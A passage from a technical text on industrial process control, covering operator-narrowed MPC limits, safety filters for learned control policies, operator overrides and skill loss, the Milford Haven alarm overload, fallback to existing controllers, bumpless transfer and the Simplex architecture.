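After commissioning, operators often narrow the limits again. In *Switching off*, the control consultant Howard Boder describes a catalytic cracker, a refinery unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. Several controllers ran the unit under a common optimiser, which operators had switched off for some time. Boder found that the operators had gradually tightened most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and many of the output limits as well. Nearly every controller was up against a limit, so the optimiser had nothing left to adjust. He calls this the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

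Each change may have been sensible when an operator made it. An MPC runs close to the plant's real limits, while operators usually prefer some margin. A practitioner quoted in Control Global's *Under the Hood with MPC* calls this margin a "safety cushion" and says its size depends on the operator's knowledge and experience. If one shift narrows a range after a bad night and nobody widens it again, the next shift starts from the narrower range.

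The usual statistics can miss pinched limits, because a controller that can barely move anything is still switched on and so has an excellent service factor. Forbes and colleagues therefore recommend that plants also check daily or weekly how often variables sit at their limits, which is called saturation. But a well-run MPC also holds some variables at their limits by design, so engineers need to know whether a limit reflects the equipment or an operator's caution. *Steady-state Optimality Analysis of MPC Control* notes that the loss from pinched limits is hard to spot by eye on a unit as large as a catalytic cracker, and proposes detecting it with a simplified, steady-state version of the controller's optimisation problem.

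Some plants, though few according to Boder, prevent pinching by locking most of the limits, so that operators can change only a few essential ones or switch the controller off. The advantage is that dissatisfied operators have to switch it off, which engineers will notice and investigate. However, operators lose a way to deal with a local problem while the rest of the controller keeps running. A plant could instead let operators narrow any limit but have the change expire at the end of the shift unless someone renews it.

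### Limits for learned policies

A learned policy is usually a neural network with no limits built into its calculation, so engineers often have to add them around it. Input and rate limits are simple to add. If the network proposes a valve opening of 67% and the limit is 60%, the software sends 60%. This method is called clipping, and some MPC products also use it. Qin and Badgwell describe one that calculates its moves without limits and then clips them. They warn that although clipping keeps the inputs within their limits, the loss of performance is hard to predict.

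Output limits are harder to add, because the software must predict what an action will do. A safety filter makes this prediction and applies the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

applied action = the permitted action a with the smallest (a − proposed action)²

Suppose a vessel will settle at 77 °C if the steam valve stays where it is, the limit is 80 °C, and each extra percent of valve opening adds 2 °C. The filter permits any change a for which

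77 + 2a ≤ 80, so a ≤ 1.5%

If the policy proposes opening the valve by 1%, the filter applies the move unchanged. If the policy proposes 4%, the filter reduces the move to 1.5%. With one variable, this is the same as clipping, except that the bound depends on the state of the process. If a disturbance raises the forecast from 77 °C to 83 °C, the bound becomes −1.5%, and the filter closes the valve by 1.5% even if the policy proposes no change.

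If a rate limit allows only 0.5% per run, no action satisfies both limits, so the designers have to decide in advance what the filter should do. Under Statoil's order of priority, the filter would close the valve by 0.5% at each run, and the temperature would be above its limit for a while.

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) test a looser kind of correction in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. They simulated a reactor that makes a polymer and gives off heat. The controller adjusts the coolant temperature and the flow of initiator, the chemical that starts the reaction. They trained their policies offline, using only records of 100 simulated runs for each of three tasks: starting the reactor, switching from one product grade to another, and switching back. The records came from PI controllers (PID controllers without the derivative term)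 with randomly chosen tuning. One policy imitated the recorded actions. Another used implicit Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that favours the recorded actions with the best results.

A separate network then estimated the cost of each proposed action, and the software shifted the action towards a lower cost:

corrected action = proposed action − step size × slope of the estimated cost

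For any given reactor state, the network's cost curve is convex (bowl-shaped) in the action, so a downhill step cannot lead towards a false minimum. The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 is the worst PI run and 100 is the best.

| Policy | Startup | Grade change down | Grade change up | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
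| Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but made little difference to the strong policy's average score. At startup, it slightly lowered the strong policy's average but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1.

These scores mainly measure how well the reactor follows its setpoints, although Durkin and colleagues call the correction a safety layer. The estimated cost is the sum of the errors in concentration and temperature, with no safety limit. The largest improvement came in the upward grade change, where the reactor has to cool down. The team reports that the risk of a runaway reaction, in which heat and reaction rate drive each other up, arises mainly in the other two tasks. The correction enforces no limit on the outputs, so a plant using it would still need a filter or other protection.

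Another approach is to give the policy fewer things to choose. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) applies this to a simulated industrial reactor that makes polymer in batches. Plants often run such reactors by a recipe, a sequence of steps that experts write and PID loops carry out. The policy can set only the 14 parameters of a three-phase recipe, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how to tune the temperature controller and when to start the next phase.

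Brandner and Lucia tested the trained policies from 50 new starting conditions. The policies broke no limits and, on average, finished each batch more than an hour faster than the same recipe with fixed parameters. For comparison, they also trained 288 policies that controlled the feed and cooling directly. Only 58 completed all 50 batches, and the best of these broke a limit in 1.54% of the states it passed through.

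The recipe helps because even an untrained policy has to follow a reasonable sequence of steps, and the PID loops keep correcting the temperature between its decisions. An operator can also read the policy's planned actions from the 14 numbers. But the training only penalised violations, so their absence in one simulated reactor is not a guarantee. Brandner and Lucia expect the recipe to be safe within a range of parameters that experts have certified, but the experts still have to establish that range.

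### Wrong sensors, combined moves and wrong models

A faulty sensor can let an output exceed its limit without any sign of trouble. If a thermometer reads 5 °C low, a controller or filter with a limit of 80 °C will allow 85 °C. Qin and Badgwell reported in 2003 that most MPC products detected a sensor fault only when the reading left a preset range, and generally missed a gradual drift within it. When a less important sensor failed completely, some products substituted the model's prediction for the measurement, so they applied the output limit to a predicted value that could differ from the actual one. If a critical sensor failed, the same products switched the controller off.

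Input and rate limits do not depend on the thermometer, so they still work when it fails. But a rate limit only slows the controller down, which helps little if nobody notices the fault. Suppose the sensor sticks at a value slightly below the setpoint. The controller keeps adding heat because the measured error never disappears, and a rate limit of 0.5% per minute still lets it open the valve by 30% in an hour. Only the input limit, or a trip with its own sensor, will stop it.

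Separate input limits can also permit a dangerous combination. In Durkin and colleagues' reactor, the initiator flow and the coolant temperature each have upper and lower bounds, but the reaction can still run away at about 365 K. A high temperature is dangerous there when enough initiator is present, and the bounds on each input do not depend on the other input's value.

For a simpler case, suppose that 5% more feed raises a temperature by 4 °C, 5% less cooling also raises it by 4 °C, and the plant has a margin of 6 °C. Either change is safe alone, but together they add 8 °C. Engineers could reduce both ranges to 3.75%, which makes every combination safe but prevents the controller from using 5% more feed even when the cooling is normal. Alternatively, they could set a combined limit:

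0.8 × feed increase + 0.8 × cooling reduction ≤ 6

This allows 5% more feed with up to 2.5% less cooling. An MPC or a safety filter can enforce such a limit, but either relies on a model during operation, whereas engineers need a model only to choose the narrower ranges. The 14 recipe parameters raise the same problem. A fast feed ramp and a sluggish temperature controller might each be acceptable alone but unsafe together, so experts cannot certify the parameters one at a time.

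A safety filter's estimate of an action's effect can also be wrong. In the earlier example, the filter allowed the valve to open by 1.5% because it assumed a gain of 2 °C per percent. If the real gain is 3, the vessel will settle at 81.5 °C. Engineers can allow for this error by giving the filter a range of gains, such as 1.5 to 3. When the forecast is 77 °C, the filter should assume the highest gain and let the valve open by only 1%, to stay within the 80 °C limit. When the forecast is 83 °C, it should assume the lowest gain and close the valve by 2% to bring the temperature back to 80 °C. Using a range makes the filter more cautious in both directions but somewhat reduces performance.

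If the model has the wrong sign for an action's effect, extra caution makes matters worse. The filter might open a steam valve to cool the vessel, overruling a policy that was correctly closing it. In a related case, Durkin and colleagues compared their convex network with an ordinary one and found that the two often disagreed about whether to raise or lower the coolant temperature. The ordinary network predicted costs much more accurately, with an average error of 0.47 against 2.20, yet the convex network's corrections reduced the actual cost more reliably. The ordinary network may have predicted the cost mostly from the state of the reactor and learned little about the effect of the action.

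A filter's model therefore needs the same kind of plant test as an MPC model before engineers let the filter change any action.

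## The operator's power to override

A controller can stay within all its limits and still run a unit badly, so plants rely on an operator to step in when that happens. An override is any act by the operator that takes authority away from the controller. The operator can switch the controller off, remove one variable from it, narrow its limits or, in advisory mode, refuse its proposals. These acts differ in how much they change and in how easily the operator can foresee the result.

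### Forms of override

Switching off an MPC stops it from writing setpoints. The PID loops below it normally keep running with the last setpoints they received, which the operator then has to manage. There can be many of them. In McMillan and Weiner's *The Route to Model Predictive Control Success* (2013), Dennis Cima, a control systems manager at Chevron, says a controller for a crude oil unit has 20 to 30 manipulated variables and 60 to 80 controlled variables. The operator also loses the controller's benefits, such as keeping the Kårstø column from sending gas to the flare. Forbes and colleagues count it as an advantage of several small controllers over one large one that an operator can switch off one and leave most of the variables under control.

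The effects of removing a single variable are harder to predict, because the controller recalculates its plan with the variables it has left. Forbes and colleagues warn that in a large controller this is fairly likely to cause moves the operator did not expect. The operator may distrust these moves even if they are correct.

The Wood-Berry column shows how large the change can be. Suppose both products contain one percentage point too little of the lighter component. With both inputs available, the controller cuts the steam by 0.050 pounds per minute and raises the reflux by only 0.004. Now suppose the operator removes the steam from the controller in order to hold it steady. The controller has only the reflux, r, and if it weighs both products equally it minimises

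(1 − 12.8r)² + (1 − 6.6r)²

The answer is r = 0.094, about 23 times the earlier reflux move. This move leaves the top product 0.2 points too high and the bottom product 0.4 points too low. The operator wanted to hold one flow constant, but sees a large step in another flow that had barely moved before.

If an operator removes a controlled variable, such as a purity whose analyser has failed, the controller stops regulating it. The purity may then drift as the controller adjusts the plant to meet its other objectives.

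Tightening a limit keeps the controller running but gives it less room to move. This suits a local problem, such as a pump that cannot take full flow, but over months such changes can leave the limits pinched too close together.

In advisory mode, the operator overrides the controller by not entering its proposal. If nobody is watching, the proposal has no effect, whereas a closed-loop controller's moves would still reach the plant. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* describes advisory mode as the usual arrangement even for MPC, with operators checking the moves and entering them. Controllers at Statoil and elsewhere run in closed loop, however, so practice evidently varies. An operator who accepts every proposal out of habit provides no more of a check than one who never looks at a closed-loop controller.

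Bypassing an interlock is different from overriding a controller, although plant staff sometimes call both an "override". Overriding a controller takes it out of action and leaves the interlock in place, whereas bypassing the interlock leaves the controller running, so nothing acts when the measurement crosses the trip point. Operators bypassed an interlock before the 2008 explosion at a Bayer plant in West Virginia. Any operator on shift should be able to override a controller at once and explain later, but a bypass should need written permission, an expiry time and some substitute protection. The distinction matters most during commissioning. If a new controller keeps setting off a trip, staff should switch off the controller rather than bypass the trip.

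### A time budget for stepping in

For an override to be useful, the operator has to notice the problem, understand it well enough to choose an action, have time to carry it out, be allowed to do so, and have the skill to run the process afterwards. The steps happen one after another, so their times add up:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

Take the vessel from the discussion of limits, which normally runs at 76 °C with an alarm at 84 °C and a trip at 90 °C. A faulty controller opens the steam valve by 0.5% per minute, each percent eventually adds 2 °C, and the time constant is 20 minutes. After t minutes, the temperature has risen by

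rise in °C = t − 20 × (1 − e^(−t/20))

The rise reaches 8 °C after 21 minutes and sets off the alarm. It reaches 14 °C after a little more than 29 minutes and sets off the trip. The operator therefore has about 8 minutes between the alarm and the trip. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Quiet shift | Several alarms at once |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 0.5 min | 2 min |
| Find the cause | 4 min | 10 min |
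| Decide, asking a supervisor if necessary | 1 min | 5 min |
| Move the valve back | 1.5 min | 1.5 min |
| Total | 7 min | 18.5 min |
| Result | Temperature peaks near 89 °C | Trip shuts the unit down |

Even on the quiet shift, the operator has to do more than switch the controller off. When the alarm sounds, the valve is already 10.5% too far open. If the operator then switches the controller off but leaves the valve where it is, the temperature will rise toward 97 °C and the unit will trip. Switching off alone is enough only during the first 14 minutes, when the temperature is still below 80 °C and no alarm has sounded. To step in that early, the operator would have to notice the valve's steady movement on a trend chart.

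Engineers can give the operator more time between alarm and trip when they choose the limits and alarms. Halving the rate limit gives 14 minutes, but the controller then responds more slowly to real disturbances. Lowering the alarm to 80 °C gives about 15 minutes but leaves no gap above the controller's limit, so the alarm would sound often and operators would learn to ignore it.

Operators can also lose time if they are unsure whether they may override the controller. Operators at the Japanese refiner ENEOS asked whether they were allowed to stop the AI that ran their column. A plant should settle that question before the trial starts, so that no operator spends part of the eight minutes looking for a supervisor. Operators can also lose time hesitating if they have to justify every switch-off to a manager who counts them.

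### How operators work with MPC

Finding the cause is the longest part of handling most process upsets, and an MPC can prolong the search because any controlled variable may be the reason for a move it makes. The crude unit that Cima describes has 1,200 to 2,400 possible input-output pairs, although in many of them the input does not affect the output.

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) reported a cognitive task analysis of operators who used MPC, which is a study of what people have to know and decide in their work. They found that the operators' displays relied on tables of numbers, and they designed a decision support system to help operators follow the controller. An operator can read from such a table that the reflux setpoint is falling, but has to work out which of 60 outputs is the reason. *Advanced Applications in Process Control* cites an earlier study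 of operators and MPC by Jamieson and Guerlain (2000) to support its view that operators need to understand the controller's loops.

More than twenty years later, Lim, Elnawawi and colleagues (2023), in *Data Visualization for Large-Scale, Industrial Model Predictive Controllers*, still described the industry's display tools as awkward, static tables. They proposed interactive heatmaps that use colour to show how strongly variables are related. Forbes and colleagues suggested showing operators where the controller predicts it will take the process and which limits are active, so they can see why a variable is staying off target.

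According to Forbes and colleagues, operators who cannot follow the controller tend to react in one of two ways. Some override it too often, switching it off whenever they do not understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others override it too rarely, handing over all responsibility to it and blaming it for every problem in the process. Forbes and colleagues add that even a controller that performs well can provoke either reaction.

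Boder points out that a switch-off can also be justified, because the controller may have a wrong or missing model or may lack know-how, such as which limit to relieve first. He recommends that designers ask several shift operators beforehand how they run the unit by hand, including which variables they move and which constraints they watch. The controller's moves will then look more familiar, and operators will more easily recognise a strange one.

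Training seems to help too. At Saudi Aramco, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of MPC at sites where operators attended basic training and talked regularly with the engineers. This evidence comes from insiders' experience without a controlled comparison, and sites that train operators well may also maintain valves and models better. Cima advises companies serious about MPC to make proficiency with it part of operator certification.

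### Bainbridge's argument about skill

Operators trained when a controller is introduced may still be unable to take over after years of successful automatic control. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about process plants, made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983).

Her argument starts from a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep the tasks the designer did not know how to automate, and must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. These are the hardest parts of the job, and operators no longer do the easier work that used to keep them in practice.

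Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while beginners make it swing around the target. After years of only monitoring, an expert may perform like a beginner. They cannot easily tell whether a temperature swing comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. The process is also in an abnormal state, which calls for more skill than usual.

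Even a highly skilled operator needs time to learn what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has only been monitoring lacks this knowledge when the alarm sounds. In the vessel example, acquiring it could take two to four times as long as the interval between alarm and trip.

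Monitoring is difficult. Bainbridge cites laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention beyond about half an hour on a source where little happened. She concludes that an alarm system has to do the monitoring, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm system fails. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heat exchanger slowly fouls, for example, the controller adds steam and the temperature stays on target until the steam valve is fully open. And if the plant installed a computer because it can process more factors than a person can, and faster, an operator cannot check its decisions one by one and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

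Bainbridge reasoned mostly from earlier studies and ran no new experiment. The half-hour figure in particular may not fit a control room, where operators also take phone calls, talk to field staff and adjust other equipment. But a practitioner in Control Global's article on MPC reports the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. He says operators quickly lose their feel for how far to move the variables once the MPC is out of service. He adds that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations, so operators still need to know the process.

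Other evidence comes from outside process plants. Strauch (2017), in a tribute also called *Ironies of Automation*, describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. Strauch, a former American accident investigator, considers the problems Bainbridge described unresolved and reports that a lack of manual practice contributed to an aviation accident. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three other fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

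Automation does not always leave people worse prepared. Bainbridge cites a cockpit simulator study in which pilots controlled a single loop better by hand but handled a complex set of tasks better with an autopilot. In another, pilots with an autopilot planned more during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it freed them to think. An MPC that holds the rest of a column steady could similarly help an operator diagnose a failing pump. This favours removing one variable from the controller over switching the whole controller off, if the operator can foresee how it will respond.

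Designers often use a scale that runs from fully manual to fully automatic work to predict how well people will perform. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question how well this scale predicts performance, and whether the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces. Operators may still lose skills, but a plant cannot predict how much from a general scale and has to test its own operators.

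Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Where the process has to keep running, Bainbridge suggested that operators control it by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. Operators can learn the basic behaviour of a process on a simple simulator, but they need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. The Control Global practitioner says accurate simulators are still too expensive for most users and hard to maintain. Operators can't use any simulator to rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends training them in general strategies.

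*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends the argument to training, procedures, design and automation itself, all of which can add to the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed, for example, that plants train operators to follow written procedures, then rely on their intelligence when the procedures do not cover the situation. Adaptive automation could also add to the problem. A study for the American nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes it as automation that changes how much it does in real time, for example when the operator is overloaded. It is meant to counter complacency and loss of skill, but operators would also have to keep track of which tasks were currently theirs.

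### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

The explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows that an override can fail even when operators have the authority to act and hours to do so. The accident involved ordinary controllers, not a newly introduced MPC or a learned system.

A morning thunderstorm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, including the catalytic cracker. A valve that should have let liquid out of one of the cracker's distillation columns was shut, but HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* records that the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering the column and eventually overfilled the vessel that keeps liquid out of the flare. About five hours after the storm, a pipe from that vessel broke and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded.

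The operators could have discovered the closed valve by comparing the flow into the column with the flow out of it. But HSE found that the control panel graphics did not provide the necessary overviews of the process. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list a "keyhole effect" among the problems of computer displays that replace walls of meters and lights, in which the operator sees only one small part of the plant at a time. At Milford Haven, an operator looking only at the valve would have seen a false reading. Each screen could look plausible while liquid kept accumulating in the unit.

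The alarms made this worse. HSE's investigators found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took just ten seconds to read and acknowledge, two operators sharing the work would have needed about 23 minutes, even without trying to find the cause.

EEMUA 191, an alarm guide that a British association of equipment users first published five years later, gives benchmarks for these rates. In steady operation, an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes is very likely acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. After a major upset, operators should be able to manage fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes, while more than 100 is definitely excessive. The Milford Haven rate corresponds to 250 in ten minutes. Even five alarms can be too many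 if each needs a difficult diagnosis.

The operators needed to shut down the whole unit, and HSE lists the attempts to keep it running among the failings. Switching off a controller would have left the valve shut and the indication wrong. The operators had about five hours, far more than the vessel example allows, but even in that time they did not get a usable picture of the process. A plant can therefore meet the time budget and still fail if its displays do not help operators understand what they see.

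In this case, fewer alarms, an overview screen that compared inflow with outflow, and an independent measurement of the valve's position were better remedies than telling the operators to pay closer attention. HSE's general guidance, *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), warns that telling people to take more care is not enough to control risks.

A plant that adds a new controller has reason to recheck its alarms and screens. Lee and Olsen (2025), in *Operator performance advances enable safer operations*, note that many plants may have designed theirs years or decades ago. Both work for companies that sell services or equipment in this field, but the concern is reasonable. An MPC runs the unit closer to its limits, so an alarm that used to be rare may become frequent. If operators switch the MPC off during an upset, they take over its setpoints when alarms are coming fastest.

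Some companies are trying to reduce the load with more software. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* describes a trial in Port Arthur, Texas, on a unit that breaks down heavy residue with heat. The software warns operators early of events such as steam disturbances and helps them decide how to respond to alarms. TotalEnergies expected faster and more accurate responses and less flaring. A prediction that arrives ten minutes before an alarm would more than double the time budget in the vessel example. But each false prediction adds a message, so a trial of such software should count false predictions too.

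### What service factor measures

Plants rarely measure directly whether operators could override a controller. They usually record the controller's service factor, the share of available time that it is switched on.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites averages of 86% from a survey that Shell reported and 77% from a study of ethylene plants. Statoil's 98–99% is well above both. The article says plants most often use service factor and operator feedback to decide whether a controller needs maintenance, but advises them not to rely on these alone.

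A high service factor (the share of time a controller is switched on) can mean that operators understand the controller and have good reason to leave it on. It can also mean that they have stopped judging how well it works, or have narrowed its limits so far that it hardly does anything. Operators have little reason to switch off a controller that makes their work easier, even if it earns the company nothing.

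A low figure is just as ambiguous. The controller may be poor, the operators may never have learned how it works, or an analyser may have been out of order for a month. Cima adds that the plant turns the MPC off if the developer moves on and nobody can adapt it to changes in the process. Retuning would help in only some of these cases.

The average also doesn't show when the controller was off. At a service factor of 95%, a controller is off for 438 hours a year. That might be a single 18-day repair, or it might be 72 minutes every day because operators switch the controller off when the feed changes. In the second case, the controller fails at a task it should perform, and the operators are probably right to override it. Even at 99%, the controller is off for 88 hours a year, which could include every serious upset.

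Service factor targets can even discourage operators from practicing manual control. If operators followed Bainbridge's advice and ran the unit by hand for half an hour of each 12-hour shift, the service factor could not exceed 95.8%. To meet a target of 98%, they would have to give up some of the practice that keeps them able to take over. The plant can avoid this by recording planned practice separately.

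The better performance at Saudi Aramco's trained sites raises the same question, because Forbes and colleagues judged it by how much the sites used MPC. Training may have taught operators when to trust the controller, or only made them more willing to leave it on. Distinguishing the two would require knowing what operators do when the controller is wrong.

Operators could log each override, recording which variable was involved, what looked wrong and how long the override lasted, and an engineer could later note whether it was justified. If most overrides were justified, the controller needs work; otherwise, the operators need better displays or training. The plant can also compare how much its product qualities vary with the controller on and off, to detect a controller that is switched on but too tightly constrained to make useful changes.

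But the log contains only the overrides that operators made, not the ones they should have made and didn't, which matter most for safety. A plant can look for these missed overrides by replaying past upsets with the operators, or by giving them a faulty controller on a simulator and timing each step of their response. It should not introduce faults into the real controller to keep operators alert. Bainbridge warns that artificially raising the failure rate would make operators distrust the system, and they might then switch it off when it was working properly.

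## Returning control to the existing controller

When an operator switches off a controller, or the controller fails, a fallback has to run the unit. In most plants, the fallback is the older controls, which engineers leave in the DCS when they add the new controller. The engineers have to decide in advance what triggers the change, what takes over, which values it starts from and how the operator finds out.

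### What triggers a fallback

An MPC often runs on a server outside the DCS, so the DCS needs a way to detect that the MPC has stopped. According to ABB's *Model predictive control technology demystified*, the server often sends a "heartbeat", a signal that shows the MPC is still running. Yokogawa's *A5.15 manual fallback, A5.16 auto fallback, A5.17 mode shedding upon computer failure*, part of the manual for a transmitter with a built-in PID controller, describes a timer with a similar purpose. If the supervising computer does not renew the setpoint before the timer expires, the PID controller marks the setpoint as bad and changes to another mode.

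The time limit has to suit how often the controller runs. If an MPC runs once a minute, a 30-second limit would trigger a fallback every cycle, while a one-hour limit could leave the unit on old setpoints for an hour. A limit of three and a half minutes tolerates two missed runs and reacts to the third. But a heartbeat shows only that the software is running, so an MPC with a badly wrong model will keep sending one.

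A bad measurement is another trigger. Engineers can set the Yokogawa controller to switch to manual when its measurement goes bad, which leaves the valve where it is. An MPC that can substitute a predicted value may keep running for a while. Control Global's *advances in model predictive control* describes one in which the user sets how long it may do so and what it should do when the time runs out.

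The calculation can also fail, for example because the optimiser finds no solution in time. Darby and colleagues note that an MPC commonly switches itself off if it cannot find a steady state in which a liquid level stops rising or falling. A brief spike in the level measurement can therefore trigger a fallback. A learned policy rarely fails in this way, because a neural network produces an action for any measurements, even implausible ones. Engineers therefore need to add a separate check, such as whether the measurements lie within the range of the training data.

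The operator's own decision is the remaining trigger, and it has to cover the bad moves that the automatic checks miss.

Engineers also have to decide whether the new controller may resume control automatically. Yokogawa offers a "normal return" and a "no return" version of each of its settings for a computer failure. With normal return, the loop goes back to the computer's setpoints once they are available again, which suits a short network fault. With no return, someone has to switch the loop back. No return is better during a trial, because otherwise a controller with a recurring fault could drop out and return many times before anyone investigates.

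### What takes over

In the simplest fallback, the PID loops hold the MPC's last setpoints until the operators change them, as they would on the Kårstø deethanizer. This works well if the unit can run for a while on fixed setpoints.

Some units can't return control to their original PID loops just by switching the MPC off, because engineers often rearrange those loops when they install it. Darby and colleagues give an example with two distillation columns, where the MPC is meant to maximise the feed and the second column is prone to flooding. They would therefore disconnect the level loop that normally sets the feed to the second column and let the MPC set this flow directly. They would also let the MPC move a pressure valve directly, because the valve is often fully open. If this MPC stops and its outputs stay at their last values, nothing controls the level or the pressure. A half-full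 vessel whose inflow exceeds its outflow by 1% of its volume per minute would then overflow in 50 minutes.

Such a unit needs a fallback that returns the old level and pressure loops to service. Darby and colleagues point out that a modern DCS can do this by running a different control scheme whenever the MPC is off.

Sometimes only part of the controller has to stop. Statoil's software allows this by grouping variables and suspending a group when one of its critical variables drops out. According to Strand and Sagli, a variable can belong to several groups and be critical to only some of them. On the Wood-Berry column, removing the steam flow from the controller led to a reflux move 23 times as large as before. If the engineers had put both flows and both products in one group and marked the steam as critical, the software would have suspended the group and left the reflux setpoint unchanged.

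The groups also suit plants with parallel processing trains, which do not always run at the same time. Suppose two trains share a feed pump. The pump's flow can belong to both trains' groups without being critical to either, so if a critical analyser fails on one train, the controller can still run the other. Engineers have to choose the critical variables carefully, because one failed sensor can stop the whole controller if they mark too many, and the controller keeps moving the remaining variables when it should have stopped if they mark too few. Strand and Sagli report that some of Statoil's applications needed all eight groups that the software allows.

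The last resort is to run the unit by hand, with the valves staying where they are until the operator moves them. Control Global's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes how a switch to manual nearly burnt a fired heater, a furnace that heats a process fluid, during a refinery start-up. The temperature rose above its measurement range. The PID loop treated the reading as bad, switched to manual and held the fuel valve at its last opening, which let in enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. The operators were busy with the start-up, and no one noticed that the loop had changed mode.

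The loop worked as configured. If a failed thermocouple reads far too high, a loop that acts on the reading will cut the fuel and upset a healthy heater. Holding the valve is therefore sensible when the reading is false, but dangerous when it is true. Control Global adds that newer devices flag a reading as "uncertain" once it passes the configured range, even if it is still accurate, and that PID loops treat "uncertain" as bad by default. The engineers who knew about such settings have often retired.

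The operator of the heater also needs a clear alert, because a change of mode may appear on the screen only as a different word next to a number. ABB lists the MPC's status among the data that the server and the DCS need to exchange, but a status display helps only if someone looks at it. When the fallback needs an operator to act, it should raise an alarm that includes the required action, for example "Heater temperature in manual, reading above range, fuel valve held at 62%: control by hand".

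### Bumpless transfer

A careless switch between controllers can make a valve jump. Suppose the new controller moves a steam valve directly and the fallback is a PI loop, whose output is

output = K × error + I

Here K is the gain, and the integral term I is the starting value plus the contribution of all past errors. While the new controller controls the valve, the PI loop has no effect on it. If I stays at its old value, or keeps accumulating an error that the loop cannot correct, the loop's output drifts away from the valve's actual position.

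To prevent this, the control system recalculates I in every cycle so that the idle loop's output always matches the valve:

valve position = K × error + I

I = valve position − K × error

Suppose the valve is 62% open, the gain is 2% per degree and the temperature is 1.5 degrees below its setpoint. Then I has to be 62 − 2 × 1.5 = 59. If the system left I at 48, the loop's first output would be 48 + 3 = 51%, and the valve would immediately close by 11 percentage points.

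In ISA Interchange, an automation society's blog, Greg McMillan cites the same formula from the society's dictionary and says the transfer should be bumpless whatever the setpoint is. Rockwell Automation's *Anti-reset Windup and Bumpless Transfer From Manual To Auto (PID)* describes a PID controller that makes this calculation automatically, or adjusts a constant bias instead if the loop has no integral action.

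The valve will still move after a bumpless transfer, but gradually. With an integral time of 10 minutes, the error of 1.5 degrees makes the integral term grow by 2 × 1.5 / 10 = 0.3% per minute. Some systems prevent this movement by making the idle loop's setpoint follow the measurement, so that the error is zero at the switch. The loop will then hold the temperature at the switch, which may not be the one the operator wants.

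If the new controller is an MPC that writes setpoints, the PID loop below it stays active and its integral term is already correct, but the setpoint can jump. When the Yokogawa controller falls back to automatic mode, it continues with the setpoint the user entered. Suppose an operator entered 112 °C months ago and the MPC has since raised the setpoint to 118 °C. With a gain of 2% per degree, a sudden return to 112 °C would close the valve by 12 percentage points. The DCS can prevent this by copying each new MPC setpoint into the operator's setpoint.

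### The recoverable region

The switch to manual at the fired heater was bumpless because the fuel valve did not move. A safe fallback also requires the plant to be in a state from which the old controller can return it to normal without crossing a safety limit. These states make up the old controller's recoverable region.

Consider a reactor that gives off heat. Let x be the number of degrees above its normal temperature. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so x grows by 10% per minute if nobody adds cooling. The old controller can add enough cooling to remove 2 degrees per minute. At full cooling,

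change in x per minute = 0.1x − 2

At 20 degrees above normal, the extra heat and the extra cooling are equal. The old controller can bring the temperature down if it is below that point, but above it the temperature keeps rising even with the cooling valve fully open, until a trip shuts the reactor down at 30 degrees.

| | Full cooling starts at 15 degrees | Full cooling starts at 22 degrees |
|---|---|---|
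| After 5 minutes | 11.8 | 23.3 |
| After 10 minutes | 6.4 | 25.4 |
| Outcome | Back to normal after 14 minutes | Trip after 16 minutes |

In the late case, the temperature rises at first by only 0.2 degrees per minute, so an operator could easily conclude that the cooling was about to work.

The switch has to happen well before the temperature reaches 20 degrees, to allow for delays. Suppose the new controller can raise the temperature by at most 3 degrees per minute, the software checks the temperature once a minute, and the cooling valve needs another minute to open. The temperature can then rise by 6 degrees between the last check it passes and the start of full cooling, so the limit for switching can be at most 14 degrees. If the thermometer can be wrong by 2 degrees, the limit falls to 12.

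### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture automates this decision. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) lists its three parts: a simple controller that engineers trust, a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, and a monitor that switches control between them. The high-performance controller stays in charge only while the trusted one could still recover the system.

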